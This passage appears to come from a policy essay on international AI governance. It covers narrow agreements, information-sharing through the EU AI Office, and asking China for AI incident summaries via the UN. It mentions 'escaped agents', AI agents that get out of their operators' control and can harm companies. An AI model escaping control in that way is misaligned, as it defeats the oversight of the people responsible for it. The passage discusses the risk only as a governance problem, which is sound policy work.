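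One way around this is to divide a large agreement into parts. Cihon and colleagues describe how a US-led partnership on clean energy got countries that were not bound by the Kyoto Protocol to make voluntary promises, which some experts thought helped climate policy. The American government rejects global governance of AI, but it might accept a narrow agreement to warn other countries about escaped agents, since these agents can harm American companies too.

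Other countries can get some information about American models without Washington's consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell in Europe and have signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office can ask them for information and share some of it.

There is no comparable source for China. Its large developers have not signed the code, and the Chinese government is outside the network of safety institutes. The UN is the most promising place to ask for incident summaries, because China already calls it the main channel for governing AI. Staff from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed to the World Internet Conference report that recommends a UN-centred system. Disclosing an accident is much harder than contributing to a report, but the request would test how committed those companies and their government are to such a system.
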